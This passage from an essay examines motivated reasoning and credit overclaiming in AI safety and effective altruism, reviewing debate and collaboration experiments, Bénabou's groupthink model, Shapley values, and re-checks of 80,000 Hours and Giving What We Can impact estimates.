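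Before the organisers announced the motions, the two sides held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned about 7 percentage points more probability to answers that favoured the proposition if they were arguing for it than if they were arguing against it. There was also a gap of about 6 points in their predictions of whether the proposition would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Neither gap changed much after an hour of hearing the other side, although debaters could by then list more of their opponents' arguments. In the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day, and most of the factual gap remained.

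Debaters with more years of practice showed about half the factual bias, but were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. Judges at the online tournaments predicted the bias in advance and somewhat overestimated it, so the bias persists even though people in debating know about it. Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side got higher scores, which suggests that believing a case makes a debater more persuasive.

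The effects on debaters were only about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. They also varied a great deal between motions, and debaters' donations to related charities barely changed before the debate. But debaters had no stake in their position beyond one round of a tournament, whereas a researcher who applies for a grant chooses the position, argues for it for years and may lose colleagues if they abandon it. Those differences could make the effect stronger, but scientists also get evidence that debaters never see, and a failed experiment can be hard to argue away. The debates therefore show that spending a few minutes building a case can shift someone's beliefs, but not how far a decade of grant applications would shift them.

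### How denial spreads through a group

In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) built a mathematical model of people working on a joint project to study when one person's denial makes others more likely to join in. All of them receive the same news about whether the project is any good, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague. They can accept bad news and stop working, or ignore it and carry on. Carrying on takes effort, but it lets them enjoy the hope of success until the results arrive.

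Each person's eventual payoff is

*θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others]

Here *θ* is the value of the work compared with whatever else people could have done. It equals *θ*H if the news is good, which happens with probability *q*, and *θ*L if the news is bad. The term 1 − *α* is the extent to which each person's fortunes depend on everyone else.

Suppose the news is bad. If *θ*L is still above zero, colleagues who ignore the news keep doing something mildly useful. That makes the truth less painful for everyone else, so it is easier to face. But if *θ*L is below zero, their persistence does damage. The more of them carry on, the worse the future looks to anyone who accepts the facts, and the more tempting it becomes to look away. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Realism and denial can then both sustain themselves in the same group with the same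 evidence, provided that

(1 − *q*)(*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*L)

The left side is the chance of bad news multiplied by the difference in value between a good project and a bad one. The right side is the harm each person suffers because everyone else refuses to stop. The chance of bad news matters because people in the model know they tend to forget bad news. Denial can only return them to the original odds, *q*, so it is more comforting when the project looked promising to begin with.

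In an invented example, a project has a 90% chance of good news and is worth 10 if the news is good and −5 if it is bad. The left side of the condition is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5. If 80% of each person's payoff depends on the others, the right side is 0.8 × 5, or 4, so the condition holds. If only 20% does, the right side is 1, and the condition fails. Even when the condition holds, the group could end up either facing the facts or denying them only if people care moderately about hope. If they care very little, everyone faces the facts, and if they care a great deal, everyone denies them.

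Parts of AI safety seem to fit these conditions. Since *θ* compares the work with the alternatives, it can be negative for a useless project that occupies talented people, or for one that speeds up dangerous AI. People whose skills, reputations and friends all belong to the same small field cannot easily leave it, and Bénabou expects the problem to be worst when leaving is hard. He also shows that subordinates in a hierarchy tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because leaders' mistakes affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect leaders. A few funders and research directors could therefore influence whether many others are realistic or in denial.

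Some evidence supports the model's assumptions about individuals. Bénabou cites two experiments in which people received repeated information about how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. The bias disappeared when the rank was random and had nothing to do with them. He also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of managers who worked in mortgage securitisation before the 2008 crash. These managers were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. They were risking their own money, so they presumably believed what they were telling their clients.

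Bénabou's only evidence about whole organisations, though, came from case studies and official inquiries, such as those into the space shuttle disasters. His model shows that contagious denial is possible among fairly rational people. Nobody has used it to test whether an AI safety group is in denial, and a group that stays hopeful after bad news may just have good morale. He points out that such optimism is valuable as long as carrying on still does some good.

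### When people underrate their work

In a footnote, Bénabou considers people who hate disappointment more than they enjoy looking forward to success. They would prefer to expect too little, and a group of them could fall into "defensive pessimism" together. He thinks this case is less common, but people who have worked with anxious, conscientious colleagues will recognise it.

The evidence for underestimation in and around AI safety is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* once took a quiz that tests whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, and came out quite underconfident because lower numbers felt safer. Another made predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus for a few months and learned to be slightly more confident, suspecting that they had overcorrected after reading about expert forecasters. Both could check their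 answers, but someone who underrates their impact on AI safety may never be able to.

Underconfidence can raise an impact estimate as well as lower it. A cautious person who avoids extreme probabilities may say 20% when the evidence supports 10%, which doubles the estimate. Feeling that one's own contribution is nothing special more clearly lowers the estimate. If a researcher thinks there is an 85% chance that somebody else would have done the same work, when the right figure is 70%, their estimate falls by half. Experiments on how people divide credit for joint work, covered in the next section, are a better guide to how people judge this probability than anecdotes about impostor syndrome.

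Norms of modesty can also distort an estimate in either direction. A modest newcomer defers to people with more experience, and if those people are too optimistic, the newcomer will be too. Herd adds that deference makes a group overconfident. If one person adopts an expert's view and someone else counts both opinions as evidence, that person has counted the expert's view twice.

It is harder to say in which direction pessimism about AI distorts an estimate of impact. The forum writer Violet Hour acknowledges that people have plenty of incentives to believe rosy conclusions, but argues that those who reached a gloomy one by faulty reasoning won't necessarily welcome a correction, because it is hard to accept that they could have done better at a task they care about. Attachment to gloom can raise a researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but it can also lower their estimate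 of the chance that any research will succeed. If the first is ten times too high and the second ten times too low, the errors cancel out in the estimate of impact. Many people who fear AI are also technology enthusiasts who would love to conclude that it is safe to build, and that wish would lead them to underrate both the danger and the value of their own work.

On balance, these rewards probably bias estimates upward, at least in what people tell funders and colleagues. A high estimate brings most of the rewards described earlier, while self-criticism earns respect mainly when it doesn't concern the value of the whole project. Selection adds to the bias because people who underrate their work are more likely to leave. Even if personal biases were evenly balanced at the start, those who stayed would be too optimistic. This argument is weaker for private estimates, where nobody is applying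 for money and people can doubt themselves more freely. If this argument is right, outsiders who recheck an organisation's figures should find that most errors favour the organisation.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

Having an incentive to believe something doesn't make the belief wrong, and people on opposing sides can both have one, as an online argument about money shows. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that openly works to speed up AI, had published an essay attacking the case for AI doom made by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A reader suggested that the founders' financial interests had shaped their views. Another commenter replied that the same could be said of MIRI, which he said paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably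 stop.

MIRI's defenders answered that these salaries are ordinary in the AI industry, that both men could earn as much elsewhere, and that a successful Mechanize could make its founders billionaires. Yudkowsky said a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He added that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice and kept his job. One of Mechanize's founders replied that he had publicly held his views for years before he planned to start a company, and that social circles influence people's opinions far more than money does.

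Each side had a fair answer to the charge of greed, but neither answer rules out motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky changed direction twice, and each time he publicly expressed more worry about AI, so the changes don't show how easily he could announce that the danger is small. The Mechanize founder's long record shows that the company didn't create his opinions, but a person can be reluctant to abandon a position because they have defended it for years. Another participant pointed out that the founder's evidence showed he wasn't lying, whereas motivated reasoning means deceiving oneself, and that people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about who they are. The commenter who had brought up MIRI's salaries did so to show how easy it is to make such accusations against people one disagrees with, not to accuse anyone.

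A team's attachment to its own tool can make its praise weaker evidence that the tool works, but doesn't make that praise evidence that the tool fails. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a detection tool works, and the team says it does. If the team would say so 90% of the time when the tool works and 30% of the time when it doesn't, the donor should raise that estimate to 56%. Then the donor learns that the team is so attached to the tool that it would say the same thing 90% of the time either way. The team's opinion is no longer evidence about the tool, so the donor should go back to 30%, but not below.

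The donor can still examine the team's data and arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who produced them. This is harder when the team chose what to show, because every argument in a grant application may be sound and the team may still have missed important ones it never looked for. The donor then has to look for some of these, or pay somebody else to do it. Donors have motives too, and they will be quicker to look for omissions if they already dislike the application's conclusion.

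## How far do people overstate their share of joint work?

Results in AI safety usually have several contributors, each of whom may estimate their own share. The experiments on such estimates used online workers, business students, museum visitors and academic authors, so applying their findings to AI safety is an extrapolation.

### Adding up the claims

In a preliminary draft, *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023) had 291 online workers solve riddles in groups of three. Each group discussed its riddle in a text chat for three to eight minutes. Each member then divided the credit among the three, and earned more the closer their division was to the judgement of outsiders who had read the chat. On average, participants gave themselves 51% of the credit, while the outsiders gave them 33%. About 54% of participants claimed more than half the credit,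 but the outsiders gave more than half to only 26%.

The outsiders may have missed good ideas that a participant never typed. That can't explain the whole gap, because the average share in a group of three has to be a third, and if everyone claims 51%, the claims add up to 153%.

People also overclaim when they could in principle have kept count. In a second experiment by Lepper and colleagues, students in groups of three added up small numbers in a grid, and the computer recorded who solved each one. Their claims averaged 41% to 44%, depending on the version. When asked only what percentage of the grids they had solved, they still guessed 40% to 42%.

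*Borrowed Plumes* (Kinnl, Möller and Walter, 2023) found a smaller bias among about 2,500 people who worked in anonymous pairs. Partners took turns moving the tiles of a sliding puzzle, and the researchers scored each move by whether it brought the solution closer. People who earned more for an accurate answer claimed 55% of the work on average, about 6 percentage points more than they had contributed. Across all versions of the experiment, the correlation between claims and actual contributions was only 0.12, even though participants had just finished the puzzle and knew the scoring formula.

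Overclaiming tends to grow with the size of the group. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted this in *Many hands make overlooked work* because members of a larger group have more of other people's contributions to overlook. They asked 699 MBA students what percentage of their study group's work they had done. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the students gained nothing by exaggerating, yet the claims in groups of eight or more added up to over 140%. In a group of eight, a total of 140% means an average claim of 17.5%, while the average share is 12.5%.

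The students were already in large or small groups, which might have differed in other ways. So the researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six, which competed to squeeze a handgrip as many times as possible in a minute. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) reports that the shares members claimed added up to 104% in the small teams and almost 114% in the large ones. In a further study, 1,962 people recalled groups they had belonged to, and their claims implied totals of 141% for small groups and 171% for large ones. Those totals are less reliable than the handgrip results because people may find it easier to recall groups in which they did a lot.

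People seem to overclaim more in total when the group includes a supervisor or someone else at the edge of the project. Schroeder describes an experiment in which three people doing a task together claimed about 110% of the work in total, while two people and their manager claimed 120%. A grantmaker who chose a project but did none of the research is in a similar position to the manager.

Scientists also overstate their share of joint work. Schroeder cites a 2006 study by Caruso and colleagues in which the shares claimed for psychology articles with three to six authors added up to about 140%. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) found that most authors had an inflated view of their own contribution, wherever they appeared in the author list.

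The closest parallel to an AI safety grant application is in Canada, where applicants to two research fellowship programmes must state their contribution to each of their publications. *Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) analysed 46,910 of these statements. On two-author papers, applicants claimed an average of 79% of the work when they were first author and 49% when they were second, a total of 128%. The total for three-author papers was 155%. Applicants were competing for money and had little reason to think that co-authors would see their claims. But these totals combine averages from different papers, and ambitious applicants may have done more than the usual second or third author.

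### Is status the cause?

People can overclaim without wanting status, because they notice their own effort more than other people's. In *The individual and the team in collaborative science* (2020), a reply to Herz and colleagues, the biochemist Daniel Herschlag compared co-authors to roommates. He is fully aware of the time he spends cleaning up after a roommate, but he may not realise he left a mess that the roommate cleaned up.

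If attention is the cause, people should overclaim blame as well as credit. Schroeder cites a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly in which married people overestimated their share of household chores. They were just as likely to overestimate their part in messing up the house and starting arguments, even though nobody gains esteem by starting arguments. The effect was small, and couples' claims added up to 103% on average. The handgrip results also suggest that people overclaim even when they have little pride at stake.

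Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the riddle experiment. Participants could see the chat transcript while they divided the credit, and they had to give each teammate a percentage, but they still claimed 51%. They may have been counting thoughts they hadn't typed, or they may have wanted the credit.

Collaborators may also have disagreed about which contributions mattered. The mathematician Tanya Khovanova asked several sets of friends who had written papers together how much each had contributed. In one example from *Authors' Contributions Conjecture* (2009), two coauthors each claimed 80%. One had suggested the breakthrough idea and thought that the other "just typed everything". The other claimed to have done all the work and thought that the first had only suggested a good idea. They could have agreed on who did what and still both claimed 80%. Herschlag adds that people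 tend to value most what they do themselves, since otherwise they would do something else. A grantmaker may similarly think that choosing the right project was the hard part, while the researcher thinks it was running the experiments.

Lepper and colleagues tested whether overclaiming is just a form of general overconfidence. Participants took a science quiz and guessed their scores, and about three-quarters guessed too high. Those who did were no more likely to overclaim credit for the riddle, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with overconfident people overclaiming by about 5 percentage points less than others, or by as much as 10 points more. Men were more overconfident than women about the quiz but did not overclaim more. Someone could judge a quiz score realistically and still want admiration from teammates, so these results are only weak evidence about the role of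 status.

Motivated reasoning might also distort people's memories over time. To test this, Lepper and colleagues had another 195 people wait three days before dividing the credit, this time without the transcript. The gap between their claims and the outsiders' ratings stayed at about 18 points. This is evidence against a quick distortion of memory, but people typically describe what an AI safety project achieved much more than three days afterward.

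In the puzzle experiment, Kinnl and colleagues paid some participants more the more credit they claimed, whether or not the claim was true. This group claimed about 11 points more than people who were paid for accuracy. When a higher claim also took money from the partner, the increase was less than 3 points. These participants were knowingly exaggerating, which is different from motivated reasoning. But if people exaggerate for esteem as they do for money, they will exaggerate most when nobody seems to lose by it. This is often the case with impact reports, because each organisation writes its own and rarely has to agree the figures with its collaborators.

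To tell whether status or attention explains people's claims, researchers could ask everyone involved in a failed or harmful research project for their share of the responsibility. If people notice their own actions most, their answers should add up to more than 100%, as they did for arguments between spouses, but if they are protecting their status, the total should be lower than 100%. Researchers could also wait until several teams had finished similar work, then tell a random half of the teams that experts considered their result important. Both halves would have the same effort to remember, so higher claims from the teams told this would suggest that people want more credit when it is worth more.

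Without such tests, attention and disagreement about what matters seem enough to explain a modest amount of overclaiming. Status could well add to it in a field where credit affects grants and jobs, but none of these experiments measured how much.

### What reduced overclaiming

Asking people to consider their collaborators first reduces overclaiming. In the handgrip contest, members of six-person teams who rated only themselves claimed shares that added up to almost 123%. The average for all six-person teams was about 114%, so the shares claimed by those who rated their teammates first must have added up to roughly 105%.

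Overclaiming fell even when people only wrote down their teammates' names, according to Chicago Booth Review (2015). Schroeder, Caruso and Epley asked some of the MBA students only to report the size of their group and list its members, because students who assigned each teammate a percentage might have claimed less just to make the total come to 100%. Listing names takes almost no effort, and someone estimating their impact on AI safety could start with a list of everyone the result depended on, including the funder, the mentor and the engineers who put it to use.

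Considering co-authors' contributions doesn't remove all of the bias. Schroeder and her colleagues reanalysed the earlier data on psychology articles, estimating totals from what first authors claimed. For articles with six authors, considering the co-authors reduced the total from 261% to 220%, which removed only about a quarter of the excess over 100%. Both totals are probably too high, because first authors usually do the most work.

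Discussing credit beforehand also reduces overclaiming. In another version of the riddle experiment, Lepper and colleagues told participants that teammates would see their claims, and let most groups discuss the credit first. Claims exceeded the outsiders' ratings by an average of 12.5 points, down from about 18. In the number task, where teammates always saw the claims, 24% of participants who could discuss them first overstated their rank within the group, compared with 43% of those who couldn't. The average claim was also lower after a discussion, at 41% rather than 44%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

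Discussion may change what people say more than what they believe. In the number task, participants also guessed what percentage of the grids they had solved, and earned money for accuracy. The average guess was 42% with a discussion and 41% without one. People may have lowered their claims to avoid looking greedy, without changing their minds about how much they had done. That would make a grant report more accurate, but it wouldn't help a researcher privately deciding whether to continue.

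*Percentage-based Author Contribution Index* proposes that co-authors agree on each person's percentage contribution before they submit a paper, and that journals publish the figures. A less ambitious option is to ask people only who contributed most, which is less informative than a percentage but leaves less room for exaggeration. In the riddle experiment, 70% of participants claimed too large a share, but only 36% claimed too high a rank.

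### When claims can honestly exceed 100%

Herschlag also objected to the idea that contributions to a paper must add up to 100%. If one laboratory develops a new technique and another uses it to answer an important biological question, the finding required both laboratories, so each can truthfully say that the whole finding depended on its work.

This objection doesn't apply to the riddle experiment, where participants were explicitly dividing 100% among three people. But it does matter for estimates of counterfactual impact, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a funder and a researcher are both essential to a result worth 100, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, so their impacts add up to 200 without either of them exaggerating.

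The total can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus, so by this measure neither had any impact.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for dividing the credit differently. The Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, comes from the mathematical theory of cooperation. Imagine that the participants join a project one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. A participant's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of arrival:

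Shapley value of a participant = average over all orders of (value with the participant and everyone who came before − value with only those who came before)

The funder and the researcher can arrive in two orders. In either order, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

Suppose there are two researchers, and the project needs the funder and only one of them. The funder's counterfactual impact is 100, because there is no result without the money. Each researcher's impact is 0, because the other could have done the work. The Shapley values depend on who completes the project in each of the six orders in which the three could arrive. In two orders, the funder arrives first and the next researcher completes the project. In the other four, a researcher is already there when the funder arrives, so the funder completes it. The funder therefore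 gets four-sixths of the credit, or about 67, and each researcher gets one-sixth, or about 17. With ten interchangeable researchers, the funder would get about 91 and each researcher less than 1.

Shapley values always add up to the total, and participants who contribute equally get equal credit. Under this method, a donor who waits until everyone else has paid and then completes the budget can't claim the whole result.

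Sempere, who admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", thinks Shapley values also lead to better decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each sees a counterfactual impact of 15 and joins. The world gets 15 units when it could have had 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so people who maximise Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

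In another of his examples, ten people each copy OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Since the other nine would have released it anyway, each person's counterfactual impact is zero. Shapley values divide the damage equally among the ten. An AI company that says its rivals would have built the same dangerous system is making the counterfactual argument, and it may be right that its own counterfactual impact is zero.

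There is a strong case for using counterfactuals when choosing what to do, although *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for thinking about cooperation. For example, a donor might have enough money for only one of two projects. The first is worth 3 and has a 99.9% chance of being funded by someone else. The second is worth 1 and has no other possible backer. If the donor treats the other funder as an equal participant in the first project, its Shapley value is 1.5, which makes it look better than the second. But the donor's money would increase the first project's expected value by only 0.003, so the donor should fund the second.

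Defenders of Shapley values can answer that this calculation ignores what the donor already knows. If the other funder's decision is settled, the donor can take it as given and count only people whose choices are still open. If only the donor is left, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact, and both favour the second project. This is a fair answer, but the donor then has to work out the counterfactuals anyway. It can also be hard to tell which decisions are settled, since large funders watch one another and adjust their budgets from year to year.

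Counterfactual impact is therefore the better guide for someone choosing a job or a grant, provided they also consider how other people will respond. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards. A donor who adds up the counterfactual impacts of everyone they fund may count the same result several times, as the EA Forum's *Shapley values* also points out.

Neither method prevents people from favouring themselves. Calculating Shapley values requires estimating what every possible combination of participants would have achieved, and in AI safety even one such estimate is difficult. The answer also depends on who counts as a participant. In another of Sempere's invented examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated through a government programme. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one participant, but only about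 45,000 if it counts as ten essential agencies.

People can also pick whichever method gives them more credit. A funder who could have hired either of two researchers gets 100% of the credit by counterfactuals and 67% by Shapley values, while each researcher gets 0% by counterfactuals and 17% by Shapley values. If all three report their higher figure, their claims add up to about 133%, although each calculation is correct.

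## What happened when organisations' claims about their impact were checked?

In 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, argued that effective altruists should expect to find motivated reasoning in their own impact estimates. He thought it was especially likely in groups that have ideological reasons to favour an answer in advance, get poor feedback, and have little contact with respected outsiders who disagree, and that effective altruism was such a group. He admitted that he had left out points in its favour, such as its habit of open debate, but doubted that they outweighed these problems.

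Zhang then predicted what critics would find if he was right. Most of the errors in an organisation's calculations should favour the conclusion it wanted, and a more careful repeat of an impact analysis should usually produce a lower estimate. The direction of the errors matters because everyone makes errors, so finding some would not by itself support his view. He expected selection effects to make the problem worse, since most people who argue for working at effective-altruist organisations already work at one.

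He asked only whether the cases he knew of were consistent with motivated reasoning being common. Of his main cases, only the one about 80,000 Hours has much to do with AI safety.

### Career changes at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours tracked its impact by counting people who moved to a higher-impact career at least partly because of its advice. It gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how much good it expected the change to add. By the end of 2018, it had recorded twenty 100-point changes and one 1,000-point change. All the 100-point changes were in global catastrophic risks or "meta" work, such as building the effective-altruism movement. Its examples included a law student who went into AI policy and a lawyer who became a policy adviser at OpenAI.

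The organisation knew that some of these people would have changed careers anyway, either then or a few years later. It reduced its scores to allow for this, sometimes by 80% or more and sometimes by 20% or less.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then contacted some of the people behind the top changes and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described its role as significantly smaller than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the impact of the tracked changes by a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the organisation then reviewed its earlier claims, and five changes that had scored 100 or more failed its new standard.

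A twofold difference in the benefit could decide whether the work was worthwhile. In 2018, 80,000 Hours thought that a typical 100-point change gave an important problem at least one extra year of work, about as useful as a year of its own staff time. Each such change, or the equivalent in smaller ones, had taken 0.45 years of staff time and roughly $50,000. If the benefit was only half a year, the organisation was close to breaking even. But donors and researchers had valued such changes at $1 million to $3 million each, and half of that is still far more than the cost. The importance of Cotra's correction therefore depends on which valuation is right, and her follow-up didn't test either.

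80,000 Hours found other errors. When it claimed to have sped up a career change, it hadn't properly counted the skills and connections the person would have gained by waiting. Its estimates of opportunity cost were confused in a way that probably made it look more cost-effective. But its staff had also become stricter during 2018 about what deserved 10 points, so that year's count was probably about 20% too low. Most of the errors favoured the organisation, as Zhang's argument predicts.

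Cotra's check still relied on what people said about themselves. Her detailed questions may have reminded people of the friends and other organisations that had helped them, much as the lists of teammates did in the experiments on overclaiming. People may also like to think that they would have found their way without help, which would make 80,000 Hours' role look too small. Her estimate is probably better than the original, but it doesn't measure what would have happened without 80,000 Hours.

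One reader of 80,000 Hours' published review objected instead that many of the top career changes led to jobs at organisations that choose from many good applicants. If the person 80,000 Hours advised had not applied, somebody else would have taken the job, so the gain is only the difference between that person and the runner-up. That gain could be small even if 80,000 Hours was entirely responsible for the person's career.

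The scores also assumed that moving into a field such as AI safety does a lot of good. A forum summary, *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, gives the career advice's results per full-time employee on a later scale as 10.5 for 2017, 3.6 for 2018 and 4.0 for 2019. One possible reason 80,000 Hours gave for the difference was that its advisers had encouraged AI safety work more forcefully in 2017. It thought they had probably pushed some people too hard. A high score could therefore partly reflect pressure on people to enter the field. Cotra tested whether 80,000 Hours had caused people to change careers, not whether their work then made AI safer, which is much harder to check.

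### Giving What We Can's multiplier

Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and it measures its impact in dollars raised for those charities per dollar it spends. In a fundraising appeal, Giving What We Can (2015) estimated that it had already raised about $6 for every $1 spent, and that a realistic long-term figure was closer to $60. It calculated $77 in the spreadsheet for the "realistic" scenario in its 2015 prospectus. Most of that money was still to come, so the result depended heavily on how long members would keep giving and how much a future donation is worth today.

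Zhang objected to both assumptions and credited Alexander Gordon-Brown with the points. The spreadsheet discounted future donations by 3.5% a year, a rate taken from British government guidance. Zhang thought this was suspiciously low, because effective-altruist organisations' preference for money now over money later implied a rate of 10% to 20% around that time. A dollar that arrives in 20 years counts as 50 cents at 3.5% and 15 cents at 10%.

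The spreadsheet also assumed that 4.8% of members would leave or stop giving each year, which Zhang called overly optimistic in retrospect. He added that people who give only because Giving What We Can persuaded them are likely to drop out faster than people who would have given anyway. Donations from the persuaded group made up about 70% of the estimated impact. The organisation had relied on what members said they would otherwise have donated to separate the two groups.

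Zhang didn't recalculate the $77, but later data suggest that he was right about attrition. If 4.8% of members dropped out each year, 78% would still be giving after five years. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* found that only about 30% were recording donations five years after they pledged, and its surveys gave little reason to think that most of the others were donating. The 2015 rate may have been more accurate for members at that time, who had joined when the movement was small and may have been unusually committed.

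Giving What We Can's multiplier has fallen a long way since 2015. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation executive summary* put it at 30, and the evaluation for 2023–2024 put it at 6. Most of the fall from 30 to 6 wasn't the correction of an error, so it supports Zhang less strongly than it seems to. Annual pledge growth was about 40% lower than in 2020–2022, and annual costs were about two and a half times as high. Those changes alone would reduce a multiplier of 30 to about 7.

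Outsiders have also estimated the multiplier. Tan (2024), in *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, calculated for the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research that an extra dollar given to the organisation in 2025 would raise about $13. The first published figure was 14, before Tan fixed an error about the largest donors, and a later version of the spreadsheet gave 10. All three figures are well below 30, but they are estimates for extra money, and Tan assumed that the last part of the budget achieves much less per dollar than the rest. Tan judged Giving What We Can's own method "fairly conservative in important respects", and added an adjustment for unreported donations. Possible answers ranged from 0 to 100.

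In the comments on Tan's evaluation, a reader applied a discount rate of about 10%, which lowered the multiplier for 2020–2022 from 30 to 23 and Tan's from 14 to 8. Zhang's complaint about the discount rate therefore matters, but in these newer models the 10% rate doesn't come close to eliminating the benefit.

Another re-analysis went against Zhang's prediction. In *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, Vasco Grilo used the organisation's data for 2023 and 2024 with a different model of how donations change over time, and got multipliers of 8.3 to 9.2, a third to a half higher than the organisation's estimate. Grilo had no obvious reason to flatter Giving What We Can, and recommended that donors support a different fund.

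Giving What We Can's latest corrections to its own estimates went in both directions. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation executive summary* reports that attrition among people who took the 10% pledge was even faster than the organisation had thought. But it also more than doubled the estimated value of a trial pledge, because people who start with one and later take the full pledge are much more likely to keep giving. The overall multiplier for 2025 was 7.

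### Zhang's other cases, and some replies

Zhang found few cost-effectiveness analyses of work to protect the long-term future, including AI safety. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which prepares for global food shortages after a catastrophe, had published one. An independent reviewer checked it and got noticeably lower numbers, though Zhang didn't say what they were. The reviewer replied that the estimated impact was still pretty large, and was amused that Zhang had called the review "moderately rigorous" when it was meant to be shallow. The reviewer also thought that ALLFED was being singled out for its openness and was no worse than other organisations. Zhang added this to his post.

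Zhang gave two examples from the animal welfare movement. One was a 2018 critique of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities. Most of the errors in the evaluator's cost-effectiveness estimates had made the charities look better. The other was the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and had paid a like-minded consultancy to study whether companies could mass-produce cultured meat. The result was much more positive than that of an earlier study by a more sceptical author with funding from Open Philanthropy. At least one of the studies must be wrong, but the gap between them doesn't show which.

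Zhang also observed that organisations' internal reviews rarely if ever conclude that their work isn't worth the money. He acknowledged that this could be because the work is unusually good. Readers offered some exceptions, including the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. In 2012 it concentrated on teaching effective altruists to reason with probabilities, but it saw that this had little effect and eventually abandoned large parts of the curriculum. It also ran a randomised trial with disappointing results, although the reader who described it doubted that the trial was the main reason for the change.

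The reply most relevant to AI safety came from someone at Open Philanthropy. Whenever they investigated whether an AI-related project was worth funding for the sake of the long-term future, they concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, so they ended up funding almost nothing except "meta" work, such as creating knowledge and training people. A funder who wanted to believe in AI safety projects could easily have reached a more favourable conclusion. But funders can reject other people's projects without giving up their own role, and training researchers is only useful if they later find something useful to do. Zhang replied that most people in AI governance seemed more positive about such projects, and encouraged Open Philanthropy to publish some of its analyses.

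### Would honest estimates have fallen too?

Re-analysis lowered the impact estimates for 80,000 Hours and ALLFED, and later data undermined the attrition rate behind Giving What We Can's estimate. These three cases are weak evidence that organisations generally overestimate their impact, because they were not a random sample and there are so few of them. Even if estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, all three would turn out too high one time in eight.

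Motivated reasoning is also not the only possible explanation for falling estimates. Zhang asked whether it would produce them, and it would, but honest estimates also fall if people select them for being high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Zhang had cut it from his post but explained it in a comment. If an organisation makes unbiased estimates for 20 projects and picks the two that look best, those two estimates will tend to be too high.

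The effect can be large when estimates are rough. Suppose that the 20 projects are equally good, and that each honest estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of three. The highest estimate will typically be about eight times too high. A perfect re-analysis would cut it to about an eighth, even though nobody had reasoned badly. Cotra contacted people whose career changes had received top scores, so chance alone would produce some of the overstatement she found. The optimizer's curse is a poorer explanation for Giving What We Can's low discount rate, because the organisation chose that rate for its own programme and wasn't picking the best of 20.

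A reader suggested a way to tell the two explanations apart. When an organisation looks again at a claim, it should move at least slightly closer to the truth if it made an honest mistake, but back toward its preferred answer if its reasoning is motivated. Giving What We Can does well on this test, since it has twice reported worse retention than it had assumed. 80,000 Hours does less well, because it discovered its most important mistake of 2019 only after somebody else had asked questions. It then published the mistake and used about a year of one full-time employee's time to develop new ways to measure its impact.

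Outsiders can check only what organisations publish. If secretive organisations have worse estimates than open ones, the known cases make the problem look smaller than it is. But critics who find nothing wrong have less reason to write about it, which makes the known cases look worse than the average.

Zhang agreed "absolutely" when a reader said that his evidence was itself selected. He thought his theoretical argument was stronger than his cases, which he considered strong evidence of some motivated reasoning in effective altruism, but not enough to show that it was common.

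A year later, Zhang was harsher about his post. He accepted two criticisms that people had sent him privately. The first was that he had treated effective altruists as one group, when a small core makes the most important decisions and had produced few if any of the analyses he criticised. The second was that he had looked only at things people did, although the movement's biggest mistakes may be things it failed to do. His own main complaint was that he knew of no decision that the post had improved, so he thought it had mostly wasted people's time.

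One reader disputed the low rating Zhang gave his own work, pointing out that 11 other forum posts had cited his post, including the announcement of a contest for criticisms of effective altruism. The reader added that many people might have made small changes without telling him. Another reader traced the contest to an earlier comment of Zhang's instead. Even with a public record of citations, people were unsure what would have happened without the post.

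### Why there is so little to check in AI safety

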